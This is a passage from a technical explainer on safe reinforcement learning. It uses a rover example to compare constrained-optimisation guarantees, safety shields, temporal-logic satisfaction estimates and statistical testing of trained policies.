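The signed total is a reasonable measure for a company that pays for each repair, because the rover crashes 600 times on average, exactly 20% of episodes. If each episode carries a different passenger, it is a poor measure, because a third of the passengers face a 40% risk of a crash.

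Even a bound on the positive total can allow many violations. If the total grows like $\sqrt T$, the average per episode goes to zero but the total keeps rising. Li and colleagues cite earlier methods whose total grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and others whose total stays below a constant.

### Zero violation with a known safe policy

Li and colleagues extend zero-violation guarantees to problems with several objectives. With high probability, every policy that their algorithm executes during training has expected costs within the limits. The algorithm estimates rewards optimistically, adding a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and estimates costs pessimistically.

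The designer has to supply a policy that stays strictly within every limit, along with its expected costs. Let $\gamma_c$ be the known policy's cost, $\tau$ the limit and $U$ a cautious upper bound on the cost of a new candidate policy. If $U$ exceeds $\tau$, the algorithm draws a lottery before the episode and uses the known policy with probability

$$\psi=\frac{U-\tau}{U-\gamma_c}.$$

Suppose the limit on crash probability is 0.20, the known policy crashes in 10% of episodes, and the candidate might crash in up to $U=50\%$. If each episode uses the known policy with probability $\psi=0.75$ and the candidate otherwise, the expected crash probability is at most $0.75\times0.10+0.25\times0.50=0.20$. As data accumulates, $U$ falls and the candidate runs in more episodes.

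At the start there is no data, so $U$ is the largest possible cost. When the limit is on total cost over 300 steps, $U$ is 300, and the algorithm tries its first candidate with a probability of about one in 3,000. The designer can raise this probability to one in nine by leaving a crashed rover on the rock until the episode ends and counting the crash only at the last step, which reduces the largest possible cost to 1.

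A small safety margin also slows learning. One term of the error bound grows as $1/(\tau-\gamma_c)^2$ and shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the margin can require 16 times as many episodes. A limit of zero leaves no margin, so the method can't enforce "never crash".

Li and colleagues also relax the assumption about prior knowledge:

| What the designer knows | Violation during training | Extra cost |
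|---|---|---|
| A strictly safe policy and its costs | none | some episodes go to the known policy |
| A strictly safe policy, but not its costs | none | the algorithm first runs this policy to estimate its costs |
| Only that such a policy exists | at most a constant total | the algorithm has to find the policy, and may break limits while it does |

With a margin of 0.10, a maximum cost of 1 and 100,000 episodes in total, estimating the costs could take up to about 12,700 episodes at 95% confidence. The "constant" in the last row doesn't grow with the length of training, but it can be very large. For 64 cells, four actions, 300 steps and the same margin, the bound on the search for a safe policy is about $10^{16}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

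"Zero violation" also allows the rover to crash in up to 20% of episodes, and when the lottery selects the candidate, that episode's risk may be well above 20%.

### A shield computed as a game

A formula such as $\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$ requires a limit of zero. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) enforces such formulas with a shield, a component between the learner and the environment that blocks unsafe actions. Shielding works for safety formulas, and the designer has to know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are.

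Before training, a program pairs this model with an automaton for the formula and solves a safety game. The agent chooses the actions, and an opponent chooses among the possible outcomes:

1. The program marks every state in which the formula is already violated as lost.
2. It also marks any state in which every action has at least one outcome in a lost state, and repeats this step until nothing changes.
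3. In each remaining state, the shield allows only the actions whose outcomes all avoid the lost states.

If the rover moves exactly as commanded, the shield blocks little more than moves onto rocks. But in the grid of Miryoosefi and colleagues, a random action replaces the chosen one 5% of the time. The opponent can use these replacements to push the rover onto a rock from almost anywhere, so the program marks the starting cell as lost, and no shield exists unless it is allowed to tolerate some risk.

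### A threshold for each action

A probabilistic shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. Suppose a rover at a junction has three actions with risks of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30. With a threshold of 0.10, the shield allows the first two and blocks the third. With a threshold of 0.005, all three actions exceed the threshold, so the shield falls back on the least risky one.

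These thresholds don't bound the risk of a whole run. Suppose there are 20 such junctions in a row, with a lay-by after each where the rover can stop for good. Each calculation assumes that the rover will stop at the next lay-by, so the risks at every junction are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.30. A rover that drives on and always takes the action with risk 0.05 passes the check every time, yet it crashes with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Even if it always takes the safest action, the probability of a crash is 18%.

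A stricter threshold is a crude solution because it rules out plans whose total risk is acceptable. To keep the total risk below 10% over 20 junctions, the threshold would have to be about 0.005. None of the three actions meets this, so the rover would have to park at the first lay-by. But a rover that takes the safest action at ten junctions and then parks has a total risk of only 9.6%.

### Shields that bound the risk of a whole run

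Looking at the run so far helps, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that it can't solve the problem completely. Suppose the wind carries a rover into the left or the right valley with equal probability, each valley offers a safe action and one that always causes a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5. A rover that would crash in only one valley is within the limit, whichever valley it is, but a rover that would crash in both is not.

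The shield can observe only the valley that the rover has entered. Allowing the crash in both valleys permits a policy that always crashes, while blocking it in either valley interferes with a policy that was within the limit. Heck and colleagues show that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is some environment where no shield can both make all policies safe and leave all safe policies unchanged. At a limit of 0, the classical shield meets both requirements.

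They then build shields that are always safe and allow as much as they can. One option is to assume the worst about every branch the rover didn't take. This is safe, but in their experiments it blocked as much as the classical shield. Assuming the best about those branches doesn't block any safe policy, but it doesn't guarantee safety.

A less extreme method starts by allowing only the safest actions and adds the agent's own choices one at a time. For each choice, a program calculates the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield allowed it too, and adds the choice only if this risk stays within the limit. In the valley example, whichever crash the shield allows first uses up the whole limit, and the shield blocks the other from then on. The order of the choices therefore affects how useful the shield is.

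The program can take these choices from a log or collect them during operation. If it collects them during operation, it must wait until an episode ends to update the shield. If it updated a fresh shield during each episode, it would allow the crash in whichever valley the rover had entered, and the rover could crash every time.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on small grids, two drone delivery tasks and a power management task. The table shows results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety, with a limit of 0.20. Each entry gives the risk of a run, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

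| Task | No shield | Classical | Limit on each action | Built during operation | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.479 | 0, 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% |
| Drones, smaller map | 0.240 | 0, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% |
| Drones, larger map | 0.912 | 0, 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% |

On the larger map, the shield with a limit on each action happened to be both safer and more permissive. On the other two tasks, this kind of shield never intervened and let the agent exceed the limit. When an agent chose actions at random on the drone maps, the new shields were barely more permissive than the classical one, presumably because random histories seldom repeat.

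Most of these shields reached nearly their final share of allowed choices after 40,000 construction steps. The shield built during operation handled 700 queries per second on the smaller drone map, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield, and used up to about 430 MB of memory. All of these shields require exact knowledge of the MDP. The share of allowed choices only indirectly measures how much reward a learner would lose.

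### Learning the model that a shield needs

The agent usually doesn't know the transition probabilities, so cautious reinforcement learning, which Hasanbeig and colleagues added to LCRL in 2020, estimates them during training. The agent reads the labels of nearby cells and uses a learned local model to look a few steps ahead. Heck and colleagues call this a "safe padding" because the method blocks actions that would bring the agent too close to unsafe states.

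The learned model is least reliable early in training, so a safety margin matters most then. If an action makes a rover slip 5% of the time, the rover has about a 60% chance of trying it ten times without slipping. An estimate based only on those ten trials would put the probability of a slip at zero. The learner therefore has to start from cautious assumptions or leave a margin for outcomes it hasn't seen.

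Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate this margin explicitly. Before training starts, they sample every action in every state and construct a confidence interval for each transition probability. Their shield then keeps the probability of violating a safety formula below a limit, even for the worst transition probabilities within those intervals.

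For a rover with 64 cells, four actions and five possible outcomes per action, the intervals have to hold for 1,280 transitions at once. At an overall confidence of 95%, an action that has never caused a crash could still have this crash probability:

| Crash-free tries | Highest crash probability in the interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 20,000 | 0.05% |

The shield gives each run a risk budget. An action that causes a crash with probability $r$ fits a budget $y$ if

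$$r+(1-r)\,y'\le y,$$

where $y'$ is the budget left if the rover survives. At the junctions, a rover with a budget of 0.10 can take the action with risk 0.05, which leaves 0.053. It can take it once more, which leaves 0.003, and then it has to park. The total risk is 9.75%. The agent may also randomise. At its last junction before parking, with a budget of 0.10, it could take the action with risk 0.30 up to 31% of the time if it otherwise takes the safest one.

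When an action has several possible outcomes, the agent must decide in advance how much budget each outcome gets. In the valley example, it must assign its permission to crash to one valley or split it between them before the wind blows. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every policy the shield permits is safe and some permitted policy earns nearly as much reward as any safe one. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' impossibility result, because their shields don't receive the agent's advance decision about other outcomes.

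The guarantee has several conditions:

- The safety-relevant part of the environment must have finitely many states.
- The designer must know either which transitions are possible or a lower limit on their probabilities.
- The 95% confidence refers to the learned intervals as a whole. In the remaining 5% of cases the intervals are wrong, and the shield may then break the limit in run after run.

The agent is also unprotected while it collects the data, since it must try every dangerous action many times. This is harmless in a simulator, but a physical rover can't move towards a cliff edge 1,000 times to measure how often it slips.

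The robust shields kept the satisfaction probability above the required threshold in tests on a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples per action and state. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often fell below the threshold with a small or moderate number of samples, although it frequently earned more reward. With little data, the robust shields earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pacman the intervals were at first too wide to construct a shield. As the data grew, their reward approached that of a shield that used the true model. Each measurement used only 15 episodes, with three training runs per method, so the tests can't detect small violations of the threshold.

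### Estimating safety without a model

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, drop the transition model and give up the formal guarantee. Their agent chooses among longer behaviours, such as driving to the next intersection. It learns the probability that each will finish safely from observed transitions, much as Q-learning estimates a return.

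The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales, so it makes risky actions less likely rather than blocking them. If the rover at the junction were equally likely to take each of the three actions before shielding, it would still take the one with risk 0.30 in 27% of cases, and the average risk would fall only from 12% to about 10%. The method works much better when risky actions are almost certain to be unsafe.

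Ascari and colleagues tested the shield on simulated city maps with pedestrians and a forbidden military zone. On the large map, the agent that learned the estimate during training committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent choosing among the same behaviours, and 83% fewer than a primal–dual method. Both the shielded and unshielded versions solved the task. An agent whose shield looked only one step ahead committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal, so a low violation count alone is not evidence of success.

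On a smaller map, the agent had to repeat its previous move 30% of the time. Looking further ahead reduced violations by 75% compared with the one-step shield. With an estimate trained in advance, the reduction was 98%, but collecting the training data can itself involve unsafe behaviour.

### Enforcing deadlines during training

A robot that stays out of danger but misses its charger can't continue training. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) therefore enforce signal temporal logic formulas in every training episode. These formulas can require visits to moving targets within time limits.

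The barrier function compares the time left with the longest time the trip could take. Suppose a robot has 60 seconds to reach a charger 30 metres away. It can drive at 1 m/s, but a disturbance may slow it by 0.2 m/s, and the charger may move away at 0.2 m/s. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 42 metres at 0.8 m/s, which takes 52.5 seconds and leaves 7.5 seconds to spare. While there is spare time, the learner can explore mostly freely. As it runs out, a small optimisation program adds the smallest correction needed to steer the robot towards the charger.

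The method assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, that the designer knows the speed limits and the largest disturbance, and that each episode starts where the task is still achievable. A car that has to turn around would need a more conservative calculation. If the robot can't make the required correction, the program relaxes the condition by $\epsilon$. The theorem then bounds how late the robot can be in terms of $\epsilon$, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot satisfies the original formula.

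Yüksel and colleagues trained agents with soft actor-critic in simulated episodes of 300 steps. When the agent had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, it satisfied the formula 99.56% of the time during training. A harder task added two randomly moving targets, each with its own deadline and a required stay of ten steps, and the rate fell to 95.2%. Most of the failures were late arrivals. Both agents earned less reward than an unconstrained one because they had to keep leaving the area where they earned it, and the reduction was larger under the harder formula.

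### Shielding with the MiniGrid toolkit

Connecting a shield to ordinary training software has often been harder than computing it. Pranger and Könighofer provide TempestPy, a Python library that calculates the risk of each action once, before training, and MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid environments with slippery tiles and moving opponents. For these grids, the software generates the model. For other environments, the designer has to write both the model and a function that translates observations into its states. An error in either makes the shield check the wrong risks.

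The library offers two ways to apply a shield. It can mask unsafe actions before the agent chooses, which requires a learning algorithm that supports masking. It can also replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. This works with any algorithm but can bias learning, because the algorithm may attribute the result of the replacement to the agent's original choice.

In one test, an agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping in a fixed direction. With shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, the agent earned high reward early in training and rarely fell into the lava. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In the other test, an opponent patrolled the grid, and a shield with a threshold of 0 treated it as fully adversarial. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal, whereas the unshielded one never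 learned to avoid capture.

Pranger and Könighofer state that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold. They define this threshold for each action separately, so a threshold of 0.01 doesn't limit the risk of entering lava over a whole run to 1%. A threshold of 0 does hold for the whole run if the starting state allows zero risk and the model is correct.

These tests also show that a shield can help exploration. In the earlier task with ten correct choices among four actions, suppose one of the wrong actions at each stage is fatal and a shield removes it. Random search then succeeds once in $3^{10}$, or 59,049, episodes instead of once in about a million. A shield hinders exploration if an inaccurate model makes it block an action the task requires, because the learner can then never discover that the action was safe.

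The software lists every state of the model individually, so it only works for small state spaces. Pranger and Könighofer plan to replace these lists with a more compact symbolic representation and to add automatic models for robotics simulators.

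## What a trained policy guarantees about unsafe states

A policy trained behind a shield may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield blocked, so it still needs the shield after training. Without a shield, a trained policy may still reach unsafe states, and how often it does depends on what the training method optimised. In the earlier example with a careful and a fast policy, ApproPO's mixture approaches the permitted crash rate of 20%. A rover that maximises the probability of $\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$ always uses the careful policy and crashes in 10% of episodes.

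### A safe average with unsafe episodes

The mixture runs the fast policy in one out of three episodes. That policy crashes 40% of the time, which would exceed the limit if it ran alone, and it causes two thirds of the mixture's crashes.

The rover also has to draw a new policy for every episode. If an operator instead draws one policy for each of 300 rovers and never replaces it, the fleet's average crash rate is still 20%, but about 100 rovers crash in 40% of their episodes. The theorem of Miryoosefi and colleagues holds for the fleet as a whole but does not guarantee anything about a particular rover.

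### Crashes that come late

With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted crash limit of 0.2 in the rover experiment allows a much higher real crash rate if the crashes come late:

| Step at which crashes happen | Contribution of one crash | Highest crash rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 50 | 0.605 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 55% |
| 161 or later | at most 0.198 | 100% |

This matters even when the crash risk is constant. A rover with a 0.249% chance of crashing at each step is within the limit, but it crashes in 53% of 300-step episodes.

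In the experiment, the limit on the return gave some protection, because every step reduces the return. The shortest path between opposite corners of an 8-by-8 grid takes 14 moves, and driving for 161 steps loses about six times as much discounted reward. A policy that wandered that long before crashing would almost certainly have missed the return limit. A patrolling robot that has no reason to finish quickly lacks this second safeguard.

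The direct fix is to measure crashes without discounting. If the training software supports only one discount factor, the program can cancel the discounting by recording $1/0.99^i$ instead of 1 for a crash at step $i$. The state must then include the step number. With this change, the program records a crash at the end of a 300-step episode as about 20, and values this large can make a neural network harder to train.

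Keeping the discounted measurement and lowering the limit works less well. A limit of 0.0099 keeps the crash rate over 300 steps at or below 20%, however late the crashes come, but it also rules out any policy that crashes immediately in more than 1% of episodes.

### One run against the average

If an operator deploys a robot only once, there is no average over episodes. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, examine when the number of runs changes a policy's expected score. For a linear measurement such as crashes or energy, the expected value is the same for one run as for a thousand, though the single run may still end in a crash.

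Nonlinear requirements, such as near-uniform visits, are generally harder to meet over a few runs. Suppose a rover enters the left or the right valley with equal probability and stays there, and the designer wants it to split its time equally between them. Averaged over many runs, the visit frequencies are $(0.5, 0.5)$, as required, but each run gives $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, which is 0.71 from the target. Over $K$ runs the expected squared distance is $1/(2K)$, so it takes 35 runs to bring the root-mean-square distance below 0.12.

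Santos and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks no faster than $1/K$ whenever the score is strongly curved, as squared distance is, and the visit frequencies vary from run to run. Longer runs close the gap if every run eventually circulates among the same states, because one long run then has the same long-run visit frequencies as the average over many. But if a run can end with the rover permanently in one of several states, such as wrecked on a rock or parked at the goal, the gap remains however long the run lasts.

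A designer who cares about the outcome of a single run can train for it directly. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) proves that the best policy for a single run may need to depend on the history of that run. For example, if the two valleys were connected, a rover that had spent too long in the left one should move to the right one.

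One method adds the visit frequencies so far to the state and chooses each action by simulating possible continuations. Planning only $H$ steps ahead adds an error of at most $8L\gamma^H$, where $L$ bounds how fast the score changes with the frequencies. With $L=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, reducing this bound to 0.01 requires planning about 670 steps ahead. A rover using this method also needs a simulator of its environment while it operates.

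### Limits on each policy and on the worst runs

To prevent episodes with a 40% risk, a designer can require every policy in the mixture to meet the crash limit. ApproPO doesn't enforce this, but the designer can discard the cached policies that break the limit and look for a suitable mixture of the rest. In the two-policy example, only the careful policy remains, and its return of −0.20 is below the required −0.17. The designer then has to accept a lower return or train more policies.

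Another option is the single randomised policy mentioned earlier, which has the same discounted visit frequencies as the mixture. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, describe the achievable discounted visit frequencies as a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, so the average of several policies' frequencies is itself achievable. If $\omega(s,a)$ is the mixture's frequency of taking action $a$ in state $s$, the single policy is

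$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\omega(s,a)}{\sum_b \omega(s,b)}.$$

This is different from averaging the policies' action probabilities. Suppose the careful policy visits a junction with frequency 0.02 and always turns left, while the fast policy visits it with frequency 0.05 and always turns right. With weights of two thirds and one third, the mixture turns left there with frequency 0.0133 and right with frequency 0.0167. The single policy therefore turns right at the junction 56% of the time, although the mixture uses the fast policy in only a third of episodes.

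Every rover in the fleet now runs the same policy, so none is assigned a riskier one than the others. However, the expected discounted crash measurement doesn't fall, and a rover that chooses its route at random at the start still faces a 40% crash risk if it chooses the fast route. The undiscounted crash probability can also change, because the two policies match only at the discount factor used to calculate the frequencies.

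When costs accumulate over an episode, a tail-risk constraint limits the average total cost of the worst episodes. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. In the earlier example of a policy with a mean cost of 10, the worst tenth of episodes averages 100.

ApproPO can enforce such a limit if the state includes the running total. Let $C$ be an episode's total cost. The worst fraction $\alpha$ averages at most $d$ if, for some threshold $c$ below $d$,

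$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\,C-c\}\big]\;\le\;\alpha\,(d-c).$$

For a fixed $c$, this is an ordinary linear constraint on a measurement that the program records at the end of the episode. With $\alpha=0.1$, $d=25$ and $c=20$, the expected excess over 20 can be at most 0.5. The policy in the example has an expected excess of 8, so it violates the constraint. The method adds little for crashes, because each episode has at most one crash, so a limit on the worst tenth of episodes is just a stricter limit on the crash probability.

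### What a high satisfaction probability promises

A temporal-logic formula avoids the first two weaknesses, because a crash at step 161 violates $\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$ just as a crash at step 1 does, and a safe run cannot make up for an unsafe one. But the learner only makes violations as rare as it can, and even the best available policy may violate the formula often.

Hasanbeig and colleagues require only that a policy satisfy their formula with probability above zero, so LCRL's policies for Pacman count as satisfying it even though they fail in more than 70% of games. A designer should instead compare the trained policy's probability of satisfying the formula with a chosen threshold, such as 0.99.

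When a formula combines safety with a task, its satisfaction probability gives only an upper limit on the crash rate. A policy that satisfies $\Diamond\mathit{goal}\wedge\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$ with probability 0.9 crashes in at most 10% of runs. In some of the failed runs, the rover may stay safe but never reach the goal, so measuring safety and task completion separately is useful.

The finished policy also includes the automaton, which the controller has to reset before each run and keep updating throughout. A labelling error on the real robot can therefore make the policy choose the wrong action and corrupt the record of whether the robot satisfied the formula.

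### The probability that LCRL computes

The 2018 version of LCRL can calculate a satisfaction probability while it trains:

1. The program counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, and divides by the number of tries to estimate the transition probabilities.
2. It gives every pair of environment and automaton states an initial value of 1, except those in a sink of the automaton, which get 0.
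3. As the agent moves, the program replaces the value of a visited pair with the highest expected next value over all actions.

Suppose a ledge has only one available action. In ten tries, it led to safe ground nine times and to a rock once. If the safe ground has value 1 and the rock has value 0, the ledge's value should be 0.9. The published program counts the first outcome twice, so it gives 0.91 if the first try was safe and 0.82 if it was the crash. This error shrinks with more tries.

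The results matched those of the verification program PRISM on two slippery grids, where the robot slips so often that the counts soon show what can happen. The counts can miss rarer outcomes. A crash with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in 500 tries, and the action would then be treated as perfectly safe.

A designer usually wants to know how the trained policy will perform, but step 3 takes the highest value over all actions, so the result estimates what the best policy could achieve. Q-learning may have found a different policy. In the earlier example with a risky shortcut and a detour that is certain to succeed, the computed probability can approach 1 because of the detour, but discounting leads the trained rover to take the shortcut, which succeeds only 90% of the time. Replacing the maximum with the value of the trained policy's own action fixes this,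 but the values of cells where the rover can stay forever may still be wrong.

The 2023 version instead reads the probability from the learned value function. If the agent earns $r_p$ at each rewarded step and discounts by $\eta$ only at those steps, the estimate is

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\max}=\frac{1-\eta}{r_p}\,U,$$

where $U$ is the optimal expected return from the starting state. With $r_p=1$ and $\eta=0.99$, a return of 97 corresponds to a probability of 0.97. The formula requires $\eta$ to be close enough to 1, and the learned return to be close to the optimal one.

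Hasanbeig and colleagues again used PRISM as a reference. The estimates are averages over ten training runs:

| Task | LCRL's estimate | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol two sites, 25 cells | 0.994 ± 0.006 | 1 |
| Frozen lake, one target, 1,600 cells | 0.969 ± 0.019 | 0.9720 |
| Frozen lake, four regions in order, 120 cells | 0.846 ± 0.135 | 0.9728 |
| Frozen lake, four regions in order, 400 cells | 0.735 ± 0.235 | 0.9722 |
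| Frozen lake, four regions in order, 1,600 cells | 0.947 ± 0.011 | 0.9467 |
| Pacman, 729,000 states | 0.290 ± 0.035 | timed out |

Most estimates are close, but on the 400-cell lake the average estimate is 0.24 too low. The paper describes its ± values as standard errors, but the standard error of ten probabilities cannot exceed 0.17, so the ± value of 0.235 is probably something else, such as the spread between runs. Either way, one training run may give a poor estimate. The largest problem has no reference value. For policies that use neural networks, Hasanbeig and colleagues do not guarantee that training finds the best policy.

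### Testing with fresh episodes

To check a policy from either family directly, the designer can stop learning and run the policy in new episodes. The test should use the policy exactly as the operator will deploy it, including its automaton, its shield and any random draw between policies. The program should also record each draw so that the designer can see each policy's crash rate.

To estimate a probability to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to run

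$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent episodes. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 episodes. An error of 0.05 takes only 738. The same formula covers any measurement rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If all 66 measurements in the larger rover experiment have to be accurate at once, dividing $\delta$ by 66 raises the number to about 39,400.

If a trained policy completes $n$ test episodes without a crash, its crash rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 1,000 crash-free episodes, the upper bound is about 0.3%. If one of the 1,000 episodes ends in a crash, the bound rises to about 0.47%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 episodes without a crash.

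A policy whose true crash rate is exactly at the 20% limit is hard to approve, because about half of all tests will measure a higher rate. With 18,400 episodes and an error of 0.01, the measured rate has to be 19% or lower for approval. A designer should therefore train with a stricter limit, such as 18%, and test against 20%.

Choosing the policy with the best test result also makes that policy look safer than it is. Suppose 20 policies each crash in 1% of episodes, and the designer tests each for 300 episodes. There is a 63% chance that at least one has no crashes. That policy would appear to have a crash rate below 1%, although it is no safer than the others. The designer should test the chosen policy again on episodes not used to choose it.

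These figures apply only to the conditions of the test. Episodes in a simulator that does not model soft ground will not reveal that hazard. A rock detector that misses collisions during training will also miss them in the test, so the test needs another way to detect them, such as a bump sensor or a person watching.

### Checking every possible run

If the environment has a finite model, a program can calculate the probability that a policy satisfies the specification without sampling. Fixing the policy removes all choices from the product of the environment and the automaton, which leaves a Markov chain. The program finds the groups of states where a run can stay forever, gives them a value of 1 or 0 depending on whether the automaton accepts there, and solves a system of linear equations for the values of the other states.

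Suppose the rover keeps trying to cross a ledge. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.90, ends in a crash with probability 0.02, and otherwise leaves the rover where it was. Its chance $x$ of getting across satisfies

$$x=0.90+0.08\,x,$$

so $x$ is about 0.978. For a mixed policy, the program checks each component and averages the results.

Manganaris and colleagues contrast model checking, which examines every possible execution of a model, with falsification, which searches for an execution that violates the specification. Falsification is good at exposing faults, but failing to find any does not prove that there are none. It can still be useful for a large neural policy, for which a complete check may be too slow.

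The calculated chance of getting across depends on the accuracy of the model. If the crash probability of 0.02 comes from 20 crashes in 1,000 attempts, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.031. If the crash probability is raised to 0.031 and the success probability is lowered by the same amount, the chance of getting across falls from 0.978 to 0.966. Checking the policy against the worst plausible probabilities is a safer basis for approving it than relying on the observed averages.

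### Formulas that no finite test can settle

Testing can show, to within a known error, whether a policy meets a discounted crash limit. If every test stops after 300 steps, later crashes could add at most 0.049 to the measured value.

Over an endless run, a crash violates $\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$ no matter how late it happens. If the rover passes 1,000 tests of 300 steps each, we can be 95% confident that its probability of crashing within 300 steps is at most about 0.3%. But a rover with a 0.3% risk in every 300 steps would crash in 26% of runs of 30,000 steps and, eventually, in every endless run.

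The fraction of test runs that avoid rocks estimates an upper bound on the satisfaction probability of $\Box\neg\mathit{rock}$, because a run that was safe during the test might still reach a rock later. For $\Diamond\mathit{goal}$, the fraction that reach the goal estimates a lower bound, because other runs might have reached it later. For the patrol formula $\Box\Diamond a\wedge\Box\Diamond b$, a finite test gives neither bound.

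The same obstacle rules out PAC guarantees for such formulas when nothing is known about the transition probabilities. The designer can set a deadline that matches the rover's service life and test for that long. Alternatively, a designer who knows which transitions are possible can show that the rover will never leave a safe patrol route.

### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
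|---|---|---|
| Some rovers in a fleet crash far more often than others | each rover keeps one policy from the mixture | log the policy used in each episode and draw a new one every time |
| The crash limit is met in training, but tests show many crashes | discounting hides late crashes | record the step of each crash and recalculate without discounting |
| Visits are even on average, but each run stays in one area | the constraint applies to the average over runs | calculate the distance to the target for each run |
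| The mean cost is within budget, but a few runs are very expensive | cheap runs offset expensive ones | calculate the average cost of the worst tenth of runs |
| LCRL computes a probability near 1, but the policy often fails | the figure describes the best policy, or the counts miss rare outcomes | evaluate the trained policy's own actions in fresh episodes |
| The rover never crashes and never reaches the goal | waiting costs it nothing, or the shield blocks a necessary action | count completed tasks and log blocked actions |
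| The satisfaction probability is zero for every policy | the formula or a label rules out every run | evaluate the formula on a short run that should pass |
| The rover is safe in training but crashes in operation | the shield is missing, or the real environment differs from the model | restore the shield and compare real transitions with the model |
| People see crashes that the logs do not contain | the detector misses them | compare the labels with an independent sensor |
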